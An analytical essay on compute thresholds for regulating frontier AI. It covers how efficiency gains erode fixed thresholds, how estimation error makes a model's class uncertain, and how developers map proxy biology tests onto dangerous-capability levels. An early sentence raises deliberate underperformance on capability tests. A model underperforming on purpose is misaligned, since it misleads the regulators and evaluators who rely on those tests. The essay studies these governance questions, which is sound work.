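Heim and Koessler call training compute a "very crude proxy" for risk and base much of their case for it on its practical advantages. Developers know a model's compute before training starts, and a cloud company can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Because training costs rise with compute, a threshold also keeps small firms out of the regulated class. At the chip rental prices Heim and Koessler assumed in 2024, 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and 10²⁶ about $70 million.

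Measures more closely tied to danger lack these advantages. Experts disagree about how to test a model's abilities, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose. Heim and Koessler therefore want regulators to use compute first and capability tests afterwards. Under their proposal, crossing the compute threshold would trigger duties that are inexpensive or easy to reverse, such as notifying the regulator and testing the model. The test results would then determine which safeguards the developer has to keep. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration before it carries out a full ecological assessment.

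In a scheme like this, tests can clear a harmless model that exceeds the threshold. A dangerous model that falls below it may go untested, unless the regulator can bring it into the class some other way, as the European Commission can. A first filter can therefore tolerate many false alarms but very few misses.

### The objections of 2024

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) called the existing thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. Hooker headed Cohere's research lab at the time, and Cohere's primer from the same month draws heavily on the essay, so the two are not independent sources.

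One objection is that compute doesn't determine capability. Cleaner data, fine-tuning, distillation and new model designs can all improve a model with little or no extra training compute. Hooker points to a public leaderboard on which the best score among models with at most 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 percent in two years. Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than twenty times as many parameters. These examples are weaker evidence than they seem because they compare parameter counts, not FLOP, and a developer can train a small model on far more data, which narrows the gap in compute.

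Another objection is that capability doesn't determine danger. If two models used the same amount of training compute and only one had safety training, a compute threshold puts both in the same class. Cohere compares using such thresholds to judging electrical risk by wattage without checking whether the current runs through a refrigerator or a dangling live wire. A model that searches a historical archive can do less harm than a similar model that summarises hospital notes.

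Hooker also doubts that anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but predictions of particular abilities have been much less accurate. For example, a model called xTrimoPGLM exceeded the American order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold, yet Hooker saw no clear sign that such models were riskier than earlier ones. No government had explained why it chose 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ over some other number.

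Heim and Koessler argue convincingly that other rules should deal with the hospital example. The EU's AI Act regulates high-risk uses separately, whatever the model's compute, and the compute threshold is meant to find models that might cause large-scale harm. They are less convincing on prediction, where they mostly agree with Hooker that the uncertainty is high. Their defence is that regulators impose these duties because large models *might* be dangerous, not because anyone knows they are.

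This defence gives the threshold a different meaning. If the threshold marks the limit of what people understand, it should rise as they study more models and find them safe, but if it marks a particular dangerous ability, it should fall as that ability takes less compute to produce. The AI Act supports both readings, because it defines "high-impact capabilities" by comparison with the most advanced models but ties them to a fixed amount of training compute.

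### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was the standard example of a leading model, argued reasonably for the time that frontier language models had consistently been those with the most training compute. According to Transformer's later article on large models, each earlier GPT release was about a hundred times larger than the one before. GPT-5 would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP of pre-training to continue the pattern, but it used less pre-training compute than GPT-4.5.

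*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 results from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, which makes it possible to compare compute with ability across models. The table lists five scores from this scale beside Epoch AI's estimates of training compute.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 2.51 |
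| GPT-4.5 | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.09 |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 2.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 2.22 |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1.60 |

A compute threshold of 10²⁶ catches GPT-4.5 but misses two models that score higher, including the most capable of the five. No compute threshold separates the three models that score above 2.2 from the other two. A threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ catches all three, but it also catches GPT-4.5, which scores below 2.2. For these five models, training compute doesn't rank capability correctly, but a low enough threshold still works as a first filter.

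Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to changes in post-training, the training done after pre-training. Most developers used to spend about a hundred times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found better ways to train reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI roughly estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training tenfold without losing performance. In its example, spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training achieves the same performance that previously took $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training.

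Heim and Koessler expected later improvements to be gradual, and thought them unlikely to lift a model to the level of one pre-trained with orders of magnitude more compute. They also suggested that regulators could leave a safety buffer of about one order of magnitude. A tenfold saving doesn't contradict their prediction, but it would use up the whole buffer at once.

One of their reasons for leaving later training out of the count has also weakened. In 2024, fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training. Epoch AI cites an estimate that compute for the new methods can grow tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of pre-training compute to 100 percent in eight months. Because growth that fast can't last much more than a year, Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

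The comparison also depends on which compute is counted. GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably used more once experiments are included. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $9 billion in 2025. Under a rule based on a developer's total research compute, like the proposals to regulate companies instead of models, the measured compute would not have fallen.

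### Computation at the time of use

Reasoning models also do more of their computation after training. A user can let a model think for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and keep the best answer, and none of this adds to its training compute. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a threshold could match those above it in this way. Adding this computation to the legal total wouldn't be simple, because the total would then also depend on how people use the model, and the same model could be in different classes for two customers.

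According to the essay, a model at GPT-4's level probably could not make good use of 100,000 times the usual amount of computation, since gains level off until researchers find better methods. Cost also limits how much computation can be used, but it is falling fast. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has dropped about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a score of 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents.

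That figure measures what people pay to run a model, not how efficiently models are trained. It therefore also reflects cheaper chips and competition between sellers. A developer may even use extra compute to train a small model so that it will be cheap to run. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that prices for a fixed level of performance fell five- to tenfold a year, but attributed only about a threefold fall to better algorithms after allowing for competition and hardware prices. The threefold estimate is also for running models rather than training them.

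### How fast the compute behind an ability falls

If training efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, an ability that once took *C* operations takes

C / gᵗ

after *t* years. With *g* = 3, an ability that first took 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²⁶ / 27, or about 3.7 × 10²⁴, three years later. It started at California's threshold and has dropped well below the EU's.

The value of *g* is very uncertain. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of about two to six, from a 2024 study. Ho and colleagues arrive at about six. Their model is

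capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where *k* is the gain from extra compute and *b* stands for the quality of a developer's methods. To isolate *k*, they used three families of Llama models, each of which Meta had trained by one method at several sizes. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

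The estimate of *g* depends heavily on the model family used. Llama 2 alone gives about 4 and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the full range runs from 1 (no progress) to 50. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that changing some of the statistical assumptions behind such estimates can shift them by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that better data may account for most of the gain, which would support Hooker's point about data quality.

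The highest estimate is about 60× per year, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each level of capability, it tracks the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. This is the right measure for a threshold meant to catch a known ability, because the models that have the ability but fall below the threshold will mostly come from followers, who can learn from the leader's methods and outputs. A comment on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* argues that 60× is too high, though 3× is too low. Some followers use distillation, and the EU's rules count the original model's compute towards the distilled model's total, so not all of their models would fall below the threshold.

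| Yearly gain *g* | Time for a tenfold fall | Compute for the same ability after three years, from 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ |
| 6 | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ |
| 60 | 7 months | 4.6 × 10²⁰ |

The last row is hard to believe, because two or three A100 chips running at full speed for a week could perform 4.6 × 10²⁰ FLOP. If followers do catch up at 60-fold a year, they probably do so only for a short time after an ability first appears. Roodman and Bye found such a slowdown in prices, which fell at a rate of 75-fold a year at first and 4.7-fold a year two years later.

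The formula also assumes that *g* is the same for large and small models, which *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives reason to doubt. It estimates that the move from an older network design to the transformer and a better balance between parameters and data could together account for most of the progress between 2017 and 2023. Both changes helped more at larger scales. If that is typical, small training runs have gained less than the formula implies, and dangerous abilities may take longer to appear in small models.

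### A fixed line drifts in two ways

Suppose a legislature sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP because the largest model, trained with exactly that much compute, has shown a dangerous ability. The largest training run then grows fivefold a year, while the compute needed for the ability falls threefold a year (*g* = 3). After three years, the largest run uses 1.25 × 10²⁸ FLOP, and the ability takes only 3.7 × 10²⁴. Models with the ability can be trained with any amount between those two figures, a span of about 3.5 orders of magnitude, and those trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP fall below the threshold.

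The part above the threshold covers 2.1 orders of magnitude. More developers reach it every year, which is why the fixed thresholds capture a growing number of models. The part below covers 1.4 orders of magnitude, about 40 percent of the span, and widens every year. Models in it have the ability, but the duties don't apply to them. They could make up more than 40 percent of the models in the span, because small runs are more common than large ones, or less, because only developers with the best methods can get the ability with so little compute.

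Over time, a regulator using a fixed compute threshold has more models to review but also misses more dangerous ones. The extra models it reviews are not false alarms, because if a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP had the dangerous ability at the start, one trained with the same compute and better methods should have it three years later. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of reviews only by exempting some of these models. Heim and Koessler accept that raising it means taking on more risk, and they note that better efficiency gives reasons both to raise and to lower the threshold.

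Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that frontier abilities are likely to reach open models in less than a year, including models small enough to run on a personal computer. Models that small have usually taken much less compute to train than the leading model, which suggests that capable systems soon appear at lower levels of training compute. Heavy training on a large dataset could still push a small model over a threshold.

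### Fixed and refitted breaks

Map-makers face a similar choice when they map the same statistic every year. They can keep the class breaks fixed, so that a county changes colour only when its figure has changed, or refit them to each year's values. Refitted breaks make each map clearer but make the years hard to compare, because a county can drop a class while its figure rises. In Brewer and Pickle's study, readers compared maps more accurately when the maps shared a legend.

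A fixed compute threshold is therefore better for comparing compute over time, but it doesn't keep marking the same level of danger, because the same amount of compute now produces more capable models than it used to. Similarly, a fixed break at $20,000 on an income map doesn't mark the same standard of living for fifty years, because inflation changes what the money buys. Hooker mentions two ways governments deal with this. American regulators raise the dollar limit for certain consumer credit rules each year in line with prices, while the EU counts people as at risk of poverty if they have less than 60 percent of the median income.

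Both have a counterpart for compute. A threshold adjusted for efficiency would fall by a factor of *g* each year, because each operation achieves more over time, whereas money buys less. A frontier-relative threshold would move with the largest training run, as the poverty line moves with typical incomes. The table compares them with a fixed threshold over three years, using the same growth rates as before. All three thresholds start at 10²⁵ FLOP, when the largest run is 10²⁶ FLOP.

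| | Fixed | One tenth of the largest run | Adjusted for efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold after three years | 10²⁵ | 1.25 × 10²⁷ | 3.7 × 10²³ |
| Compute that would have given the same ability at the start | 2.7 × 10²⁶ | 3.4 × 10²⁸ | 10²⁵ |
| Threshold as a share of the largest run | 1/1,250 | 1/10 | 1/34,000 |

The frontier-relative threshold keeps the number of models above it fairly steady. But after three years, a model just below it is as capable as one that would have taken 3.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP to train at the start, 340 times the compute of the largest run at that time. That model has no extra duties because other models are larger. Ho and colleagues' figures give a similar result. The capability of a typical model at a fixed threshold rises by about 0.30 points a year, compared with about 0.57 at a frontier-relative threshold, which is the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

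A frontier-relative threshold therefore doesn't suit a regulator who wants to keep a particular ability away from careless users. It also relies on the largest training run producing the most capable model, which has been less true lately. Epoch AI noted in September 2025 that most leading models since GPT-4 had used less than three times GPT-4's compute, although the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year.

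Hooker proposes replacing a fixed compute threshold with a yearly ranking of models on an index of several risk measures, and examining the top 5 to 10 percent. Hooker argues that this would guarantee a certain number of models for scrutiny, but it would guarantee only a share. The top 5 percent is five models if developers release 100 and fifty if they release 1,000, and releasing many trivial models would lower the cut-point. The rule would also select the same share of models whether all of that year's models were harmless or all were dangerous, and in the latter case it would leave out at least 90 percent of them.

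Only the threshold adjusted for efficiency holds ability constant, but it is the hardest to apply. After three years, thresholds calculated with a *g* of 2 and a *g* of 6 differ by a factor of 27. Adjusting for efficiency would also cover far more models, many from universities and small firms. Heim and Koessler discuss a related measure called effective compute, which counts the operations that older methods would have needed to match a model's performance. They think it could one day become the "GDP per capita" of AI performance, but they advise regulators not to use it yet, because it requires testing the finished model and there is no agreed test.

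They also treat *g* as the upper limit on how fast a threshold needs to fall, since the same ability can become less dangerous over time. For example, a model that finds software flaws is less of a threat once companies have used similar models to fix those flaws. But an ability can also become more dangerous if more people who want to misuse it get access.

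## How reliable is a model's class when its compute is only estimated?

DeepSeek-V4-Pro's estimated training compute is 3 percent below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Outsiders' estimates of compute can be off by far more than 3 percent, so the model may be above the threshold. Map-makers have the same problem when they use survey data to class areas, and they have developed ways to measure how easily an error in the data could change an area's class.

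### Survey error on maps

The American Community Survey, a major source of income data for American maps, reaches about 2 percent of the population each year. The Census Bureau publishes a margin of error with each figure, and the true value should lie within that margin about nine times in ten. Suppose two counties have estimated median incomes of $49,000 and $51,000, each with a margin of $3,000, and a map has a class break at $50,000. The map shades the counties differently, although sampling error could easily account for the $2,000 gap.

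Ordinary class breaks don't account for these margins. Wong (2021), in *Issues in the Current Practices of Spatial Cluster Detection*, warns that maps can therefore put statistically similar values in different classes and statistically different ones in the same class. Cluster-detection tools have a similar fault. In Wong's data on American obesity rates, one tool put New Hampshire in a cluster of low-obesity states but left out Maine, although the two states' rates were not statistically different. More than half the pairs of states inside the cluster had statistically different rates.

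In 2007, Xiao, Calder and Armstrong defined the robustness of a classification as the statistical confidence that each area's true value falls in its mapped class. In a normal distribution, 90 percent of values lie within 1.645 standard errors of the mean, so a 90 percent margin of error of $3,000 implies a standard error of about $1,824. The county at $49,000 is $1,000, or 0.55 standard errors, below the break. It has a 29 percent chance of having a true value above the break, so its class is 71 percent robust.

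*A Classification Method for Choropleth Maps Incorporating Data Reliability Information* (Sun, Wong and Kronenfeld, 2015) defines separability as the level of certainty that values in different classes are statistically different. Its procedure finds the breaks with the highest separability for a given number of classes, and the map's legend shows the separability at each break.

A related index takes two classes and averages the probability that each area in them doesn't really belong to the other class. For median household incomes in Iowa's counties from 2006 to 2010, the index between neighbouring classes ranged from 56 to 71 percent under natural breaks, 62 to 82 percent under equal intervals and 47 to 62 percent under quantiles. Quantiles probably did worst because they put the same number of areas in each class, which often places a break between two nearly equal values. This ranking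 applies only to this dataset, but it shows that natural breaks lose their main advantage once the values are uncertain. The 47 percent figure is odd, because an area should have at least an even chance of belonging on the side of the break where its estimate falls. The index is therefore safer to use for comparing methods than as a literal probability.

Map-makers can also set a limit in advance on how much misplacement they will accept. The method in *A Choropleth Map Classification Scheme with Control of Robustness* (Mu and Tong, 2019) then looks for the best breaks within that limit. Tests on survey data in *Mapping uncertain geographical attributes* (2020) suggest that making classes more robust makes the values within them less similar. A break is safest in a wide gap between values, and in skewed data the wide gaps are mostly among the few extreme values. *Optimal Map Classification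 Incorporating Uncertainty Information* reports that methods which allow for error often put most observations in a single class.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The first method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

*N* is the number of chips, *L* the length of training in seconds, *H* the peak number of operations each chip can perform per second, and *U* the utilisation, the share of that peak the chips achieve. Utilisation is usually the hardest of these to find. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for its database, gives 30 to 50 percent as typical for large training runs. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, gives a wider range of 20 to 60 percent.

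The utilisation assumed in an estimate can decide a model's class. The European Commission's guidelines describe an unnamed image model that used 200,000 A100 chip-hours. With a peak of 300 trillion operations per second and an assumed utilisation of 50 percent, the total is 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the Commission's lower threshold of 10²³. If the assumed utilisation were 45 percent, the total would be 9.7 × 10²² FLOP, and the model would fall just below the threshold.

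The second method counts the operations from the model's size and training data:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training data. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens, which comes to 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

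Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters count toward the compute estimate. An outsider who knows that a model has 400 billion parameters, but not that it uses only 40 billion per token, would overestimate its compute tenfold. The formula works well for models that use all their parameters. For Llama 3.1-405B, Erben and colleagues report that it gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while a more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, about 7 percent more. They also cite earlier work in which the results of the hardware and counting methods differed by at most a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some inputs.

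When a developer publishes neither kind of detail, Epoch AI sometimes estimates compute from test scores, using a curve fitted to models whose compute is known. This fails if the model's training was unusually efficient. A curve fitted to models like GPT-4.5 would have overestimated GPT-5's compute, because GPT-5 scores higher than those models but used much less compute. Epoch AI also warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, since the estimates are themselves based on the scores.

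### What outsiders and developers know

Epoch AI gives each model in its database one of three confidence labels, each with a 90 percent interval.

| Label | 90 percent interval | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 either way | The developer reported the figure or nearly all the inputs |
| Likely | Factor of 10 either way | An important input is ambiguous |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 either way | Credible ranges for unreported hardware and training time |

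Epoch AI's label describes the least certain of three figures (compute, parameters and amount of data), so a model's compute estimate may be more certain than its label. Epoch AI gives GPT-4 as an example of a Speculative estimate. GPT-4's compute estimate is 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with an interval from about 7 × 10²³ to 6.5 × 10²⁶, which includes both the EU and Californian thresholds.

Large errors do happen, as Epoch AI's sixfold revision of its estimate for GPT-4.5 shows.

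A developer can estimate compute from its own records. Erben and colleagues argue that any major developer will keep careful accounts of its compute because it is so expensive. Hardware failures add little error. While Meta trained Llama 3, a chip failed about every three hours, but this lowered utilisation by only an estimated 1 percent. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators use the hardware method, because it is simple and doesn't reveal a model's design, and check the result with the counting method.

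The Commission accepts either method, provided the developer believes its estimate is accurate within 30 percent. It allows this margin partly because developers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. A developer that reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could meet this standard even if the true total were 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is above the 10²⁵ threshold. For any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the true total could be on either side of the threshold.

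Even with exact records, a model's total depends on which compute is counted. The Commission includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data, even for samples the developer throws away, but excludes tests of the finished model and failed experiments. In distillation, it also excludes the compute that trained the original model, although the post on Technology's Legal Edge had reported that this was included. A model distilled with 10²⁴ FLOP from an original that took 2 × 10²⁵ would therefore be below the EU threshold, unless generating its training data took a great deal more compute.

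Epoch AI records fine-tuning compute in a separate column, while the EU counts it toward the legal total. Epoch's main figure can therefore be lower than the legal total even when it is accurate. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a small amount of fine-tuning could be enough to bring the legal total over the EU threshold.

### The chance that a model is in the wrong class

Errors in compute estimates multiply. If the assumed utilisation is twice the true figure, the whole estimate is twice as high as it should be. It makes sense, then, to treat the error as normal on a logarithmic scale, where twice too high and twice too low are equally far from the truth. If the 90 percent interval around an estimate *E* extends a factor of *k* either way, the distance to a threshold *T* in standard errors is

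z = 1.645 × log(T / E) / log(k)

The chance that the true figure is above *T* is the share of a normal distribution more than *z* standard errors above its mean.

Suppose a model's compute is estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with an interval of a factor of two in each direction. The threshold of 10²⁵ is 1.25 times the estimate, so *z* is 1.645 × 0.097 / 0.301, or 0.53. The model's true compute has about a 30 percent chance of being above the threshold, almost the same as the chance that the county at $49,000 is above $50,000. With the same interval, an estimate of 3 × 10²⁵ is 2.6 standard errors above the threshold, and the chance that the true compute is below it is about 0.5 percent.

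If the developer's 30 percent margin is taken to mean a 90 percent chance that true compute is within a factor of 1.3 of the estimate, the chance that the model estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP is actually above the 10²⁵ threshold falls from 30 percent to 8 percent. The Commission doesn't attach a probability to its margin, so the 8 percent is only a rough guide.

The table applies the formula to real models. Each percentage is the chance that a model's true compute is on the other side of 10²⁵ from its estimate, for a given interval width.

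| Model | Estimate (FLOP) | Factor of 2 | Factor of 3 | Factor of 10 | Factor of 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Under 0.1% | 2% | 17% | 26% |
| GPT-4 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 4% | 13% | 30% | 36% |
| Qwen3-Max | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 17% | 27% | 39% | 42% |
| Pangu Ultra | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 41% | 44% | 47% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 47% | 48% | 49% | 49% |
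| Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10²³ | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 4% | 13% |

The compute estimates for Pangu Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro are almost no help in determining which side of the threshold each model is on. Narrowing the interval from a factor of 31 to a factor of two barely helps, because both models are so close to the threshold. Even at a factor of 1.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro would have a 42 percent chance of being above it. Only the developer's records can settle its class, unless the regulator uses other evidence or puts a buffer zone around the threshold.

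Llama 3.1-405B is far enough above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ that refining its compute estimate would not change its class. The estimate would have to be almost four times too high for the model to fall below the threshold, and the simple and detailed calculations differ by only 7 percent. Grok 4 is so far above the EU threshold that even a very poor estimate would be enough to classify it. But it is only five times above California's threshold of 10²⁶, and with an interval of a factor of ten it would have a 13 percent chance of being below.

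GPT-4 is an intermediate case, and the general label may overstate the doubt about its class. According to a report that Erben and colleagues cite, OpenAI trained it on about 25,000 A100 chips. At 35 percent utilisation, that many chips would reach the EU threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about six weeks, and large training runs usually last two to four months. If the report is right, the chance that GPT-4 is below the threshold is well under 36 percent.

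The formula also assumes that an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. Estimates may be too high more often, because small training runs are more common than large ones. Leaving out some of the compute, such as that used for fine-tuning, makes an estimate more likely to be too low.

### Reliable lines can make poor classes

The map-makers' trade-off also applies to AI models. The table compares three places to draw a single line through the twelve models sorted earlier under six schemes. GPT-4 and Pangu Ultra are not among the twelve. Every compute estimate is assumed to have an interval of a factor of three. Goodness of variance fit, calculated on the logarithmic scale, measures how similar in compute the models in each class are.

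| Line (FLOP) | Models above | Average number in the wrong class | Goodness of variance fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 6 | 1.3 | 0.66 |
| 10²⁶ | 1 | 0.4 | 0.45 |
| 1.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

The EU threshold falls in the crowded middle of the list, where several models are close enough to it that an error in their compute estimates could put them on the wrong side. The most reliable of the three thresholds, 1.8 × 10²⁶, is in the middle of the wide gap between GPT-5 and Grok 4. But a regulator who chose it only to avoid misclassification would regulate Grok 4 and none of the other eleven models, from GPT-5 down to Phi-4.

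An average can also hide the doubtful cases. With the line at 10²⁵, the twelve models' classes are 89 percent robust on average, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro's is only 52 percent. *A general model for creating robust choropleth maps* (Mu and Tong, 2022) lets map-makers choose a measure of robustness that suits their purpose. For legal duties, the model with the least certain class seems more important than the average, because each developer has to know whether the duties apply to it.

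The number of models above a line is more reliable than the list of those models. Six of the twelve estimates are above 10²⁵, and the average true number is 6.4. On average, 0.83 models are wrongly placed below the line and 0.47 above it, so the mistakes largely cancel in the total. They cancel only if the errors in the estimates are independent. If researchers assume too low a utilisation for every model, all the estimates will be too low, and so will the count.

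An error shared by two models' compute estimates matters less for ranking the models than for classifying them. If both estimates are wrong by the same proportion, their order is still right, but one or both models may be on the wrong side of the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold. If Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro instead have independent errors of a factor of two, there is about a 23 percent chance that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used more compute, although its estimate is lower.

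### Errors in a moving line

An error in one model's compute estimate can change only that model's class if the threshold is fixed. On a map where the breaks between classes are refitted to the data, an error in one area's value can also change the classes of other areas. *Exploring the Sensitivity of Choropleths under Attribute Uncertainty*, by Huang, Lu and colleagues, varies each area's value within its error range, reclassifies the whole map each time, and counts how many areas change class.

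Under a frontier-relative threshold, an error in one model's estimate can also change another model's class. If the threshold is one tenth of the compute of the largest known run, Grok 4's estimate puts it at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and GPT-5 is above it at 6.6 × 10²⁵. If Grok 4 really used three times its estimate, the threshold should be 1.5 × 10²⁶, and GPT-5 would be below it. An overestimate of Grok 4 would matter less, because GPT-4.5 is the next largest known run, at 3.8 × 10²⁶, and would keep the threshold from falling below 3.8 × 10²⁵. The largest of several uncertain estimates also tends to be too high, which would set the threshold too high and exempt models that should be above it. A regulator using such a rule would need reliable records from the developer of the largest model to classify other developers' models.

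## How do AI developers decide that a model has reached a dangerous capability level?

Developers can usually tell from their own records whether a model's training exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, but not whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. To assess that, they test the model on related skills, then judge whether the results fit a level that their safety framework describes in words. Both steps can introduce errors, most of which are harder to measure than an error in a compute estimate.

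### Three frameworks on biological risk

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been at version 3.4 since July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has been at version 3.1 since April. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026. In November, OpenAI was still classing models as High or Critical.

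All three cover biological weapons. The table gives the wording of Google DeepMind's level from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower level | CB-1: could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon | High: could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological threat | Critical capability level: helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
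| Upper level | CB-2: could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons | Critical: could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or complete the whole process without people | None in that version |
| Consequence | Safeguards that block dangerous biology requests for general users | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical | Security and deployment safeguards, some of them applied before the level is reached |

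The lower levels at Anthropic and OpenAI are nearly the same, so a model that reaches one would probably reach the other. The upper levels differ more. For example, a model might let an experienced virologist design a dangerous new agent but be little use to a team without such an expert. That model would fit OpenAI's description of Critical because it enables an expert, but it wouldn't clearly fit Anthropic's CB-2 because the team would still need the expert.

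Google DeepMind's level depends on expected harm, and so partly on how many people might try to cause it. A model could give a novice real help and still fall below the level if hardly anyone was likely to use that help. Since April 2026, the company has also had "tracked capability levels" in certain domains, according to an addition to its earlier announcement (Google DeepMind, 2025).

The differences are larger in cybersecurity. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards. It calls the model's cyber abilities the strongest of any model Anthropic had released, but its summary reports the cyber tests separately from those under the Responsible Scaling Policy and assigns no cyber level. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists scores on ExploitGym, a test of turning known software flaws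 into working attacks. Fable 5.1 scored 30.4 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, scored 30.3 percent. The two companies may have run the test differently, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but the companies apparently classified much the same ability differently.

Even within one company, a description in words can leave the cut-point unclear. Anthropic's description of its capability level for automated AI research included AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that people could read this as doubling either the rate at which AI improves or the productivity of researchers. The second reading would put the cut-point lower. Progress also depends on computing power, so researchers could become twice as productive without AI improving twice as fast. Anthropic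 clarified that it meant the first reading.

### From a description to a pass mark

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the clearest example of how a developer gets from test scores to a capability level, because it publishes pass marks for several biology tests. Nobody can test directly whether a model could produce a new biological weapon, so OpenAI judged whether the model had reached the Critical level by using proxy tests, which measure skills needed to produce one.

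One proxy uses an academic experiment in which viruses that infect bacteria evolved alongside their hosts. The model predicts which mutations appeared and is scored by negative log-likelihood, which is lower when it gave those mutations more probability. OpenAI set the pass mark at 9.40. Astra scored 13.13, and a "helpful-only" version, trained not to refuse requests, scored 12.58. If these scores are averages per prediction in natural logarithms, Astra would have needed to give the actual mutations about 40 times as much probability to pass.

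OpenAI also reported two older tests that it was retiring.

| Test | Pass mark for concern | Basis for the pass mark | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting virus mutations | 9.40 or lower | A statistical baseline, internal discussion and a survey of 14 experts | 13.13 | Not given |
| Picking the protein that binds to a target | 30% | A survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | 0.0% | 7.6% |
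| Designing DNA that attracts a given protein | Beats an existing tool 90% of the time | A survey of 20 experts and OpenAI's own specialists | 11.27% | 13.7% |

OpenAI gives stronger reasons for some of these pass marks than for others. For the DNA test, it argued that the existing tool, Ledidi, is simple and free, so only a model that nearly always beats it would be a real change. That explains why the pass mark is high, but not why it is 90 percent instead of 80. OpenAI calls its marks "indicative" and concedes that setting one for the virus test is difficult. Astra's scores were so far from all three marks that moderate changes to them would not have changed the result.

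A bigger doubt is whether the proxies track dangerous capability. OpenAI points out that the viruses in its test infect bacteria, so the task itself is not threatening. A model could pass the test and still be unable to help with a weapon, or fail it and still be dangerous through some other skill. The pass mark is a cut-point on the proxy, and developers are guessing where it falls relative to the dangerous capability level, much as with cut-points in training compute.

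Experts then weigh the test results together. Under OpenAI's framework, a group of company leaders called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. The company's leadership makes the final decision.

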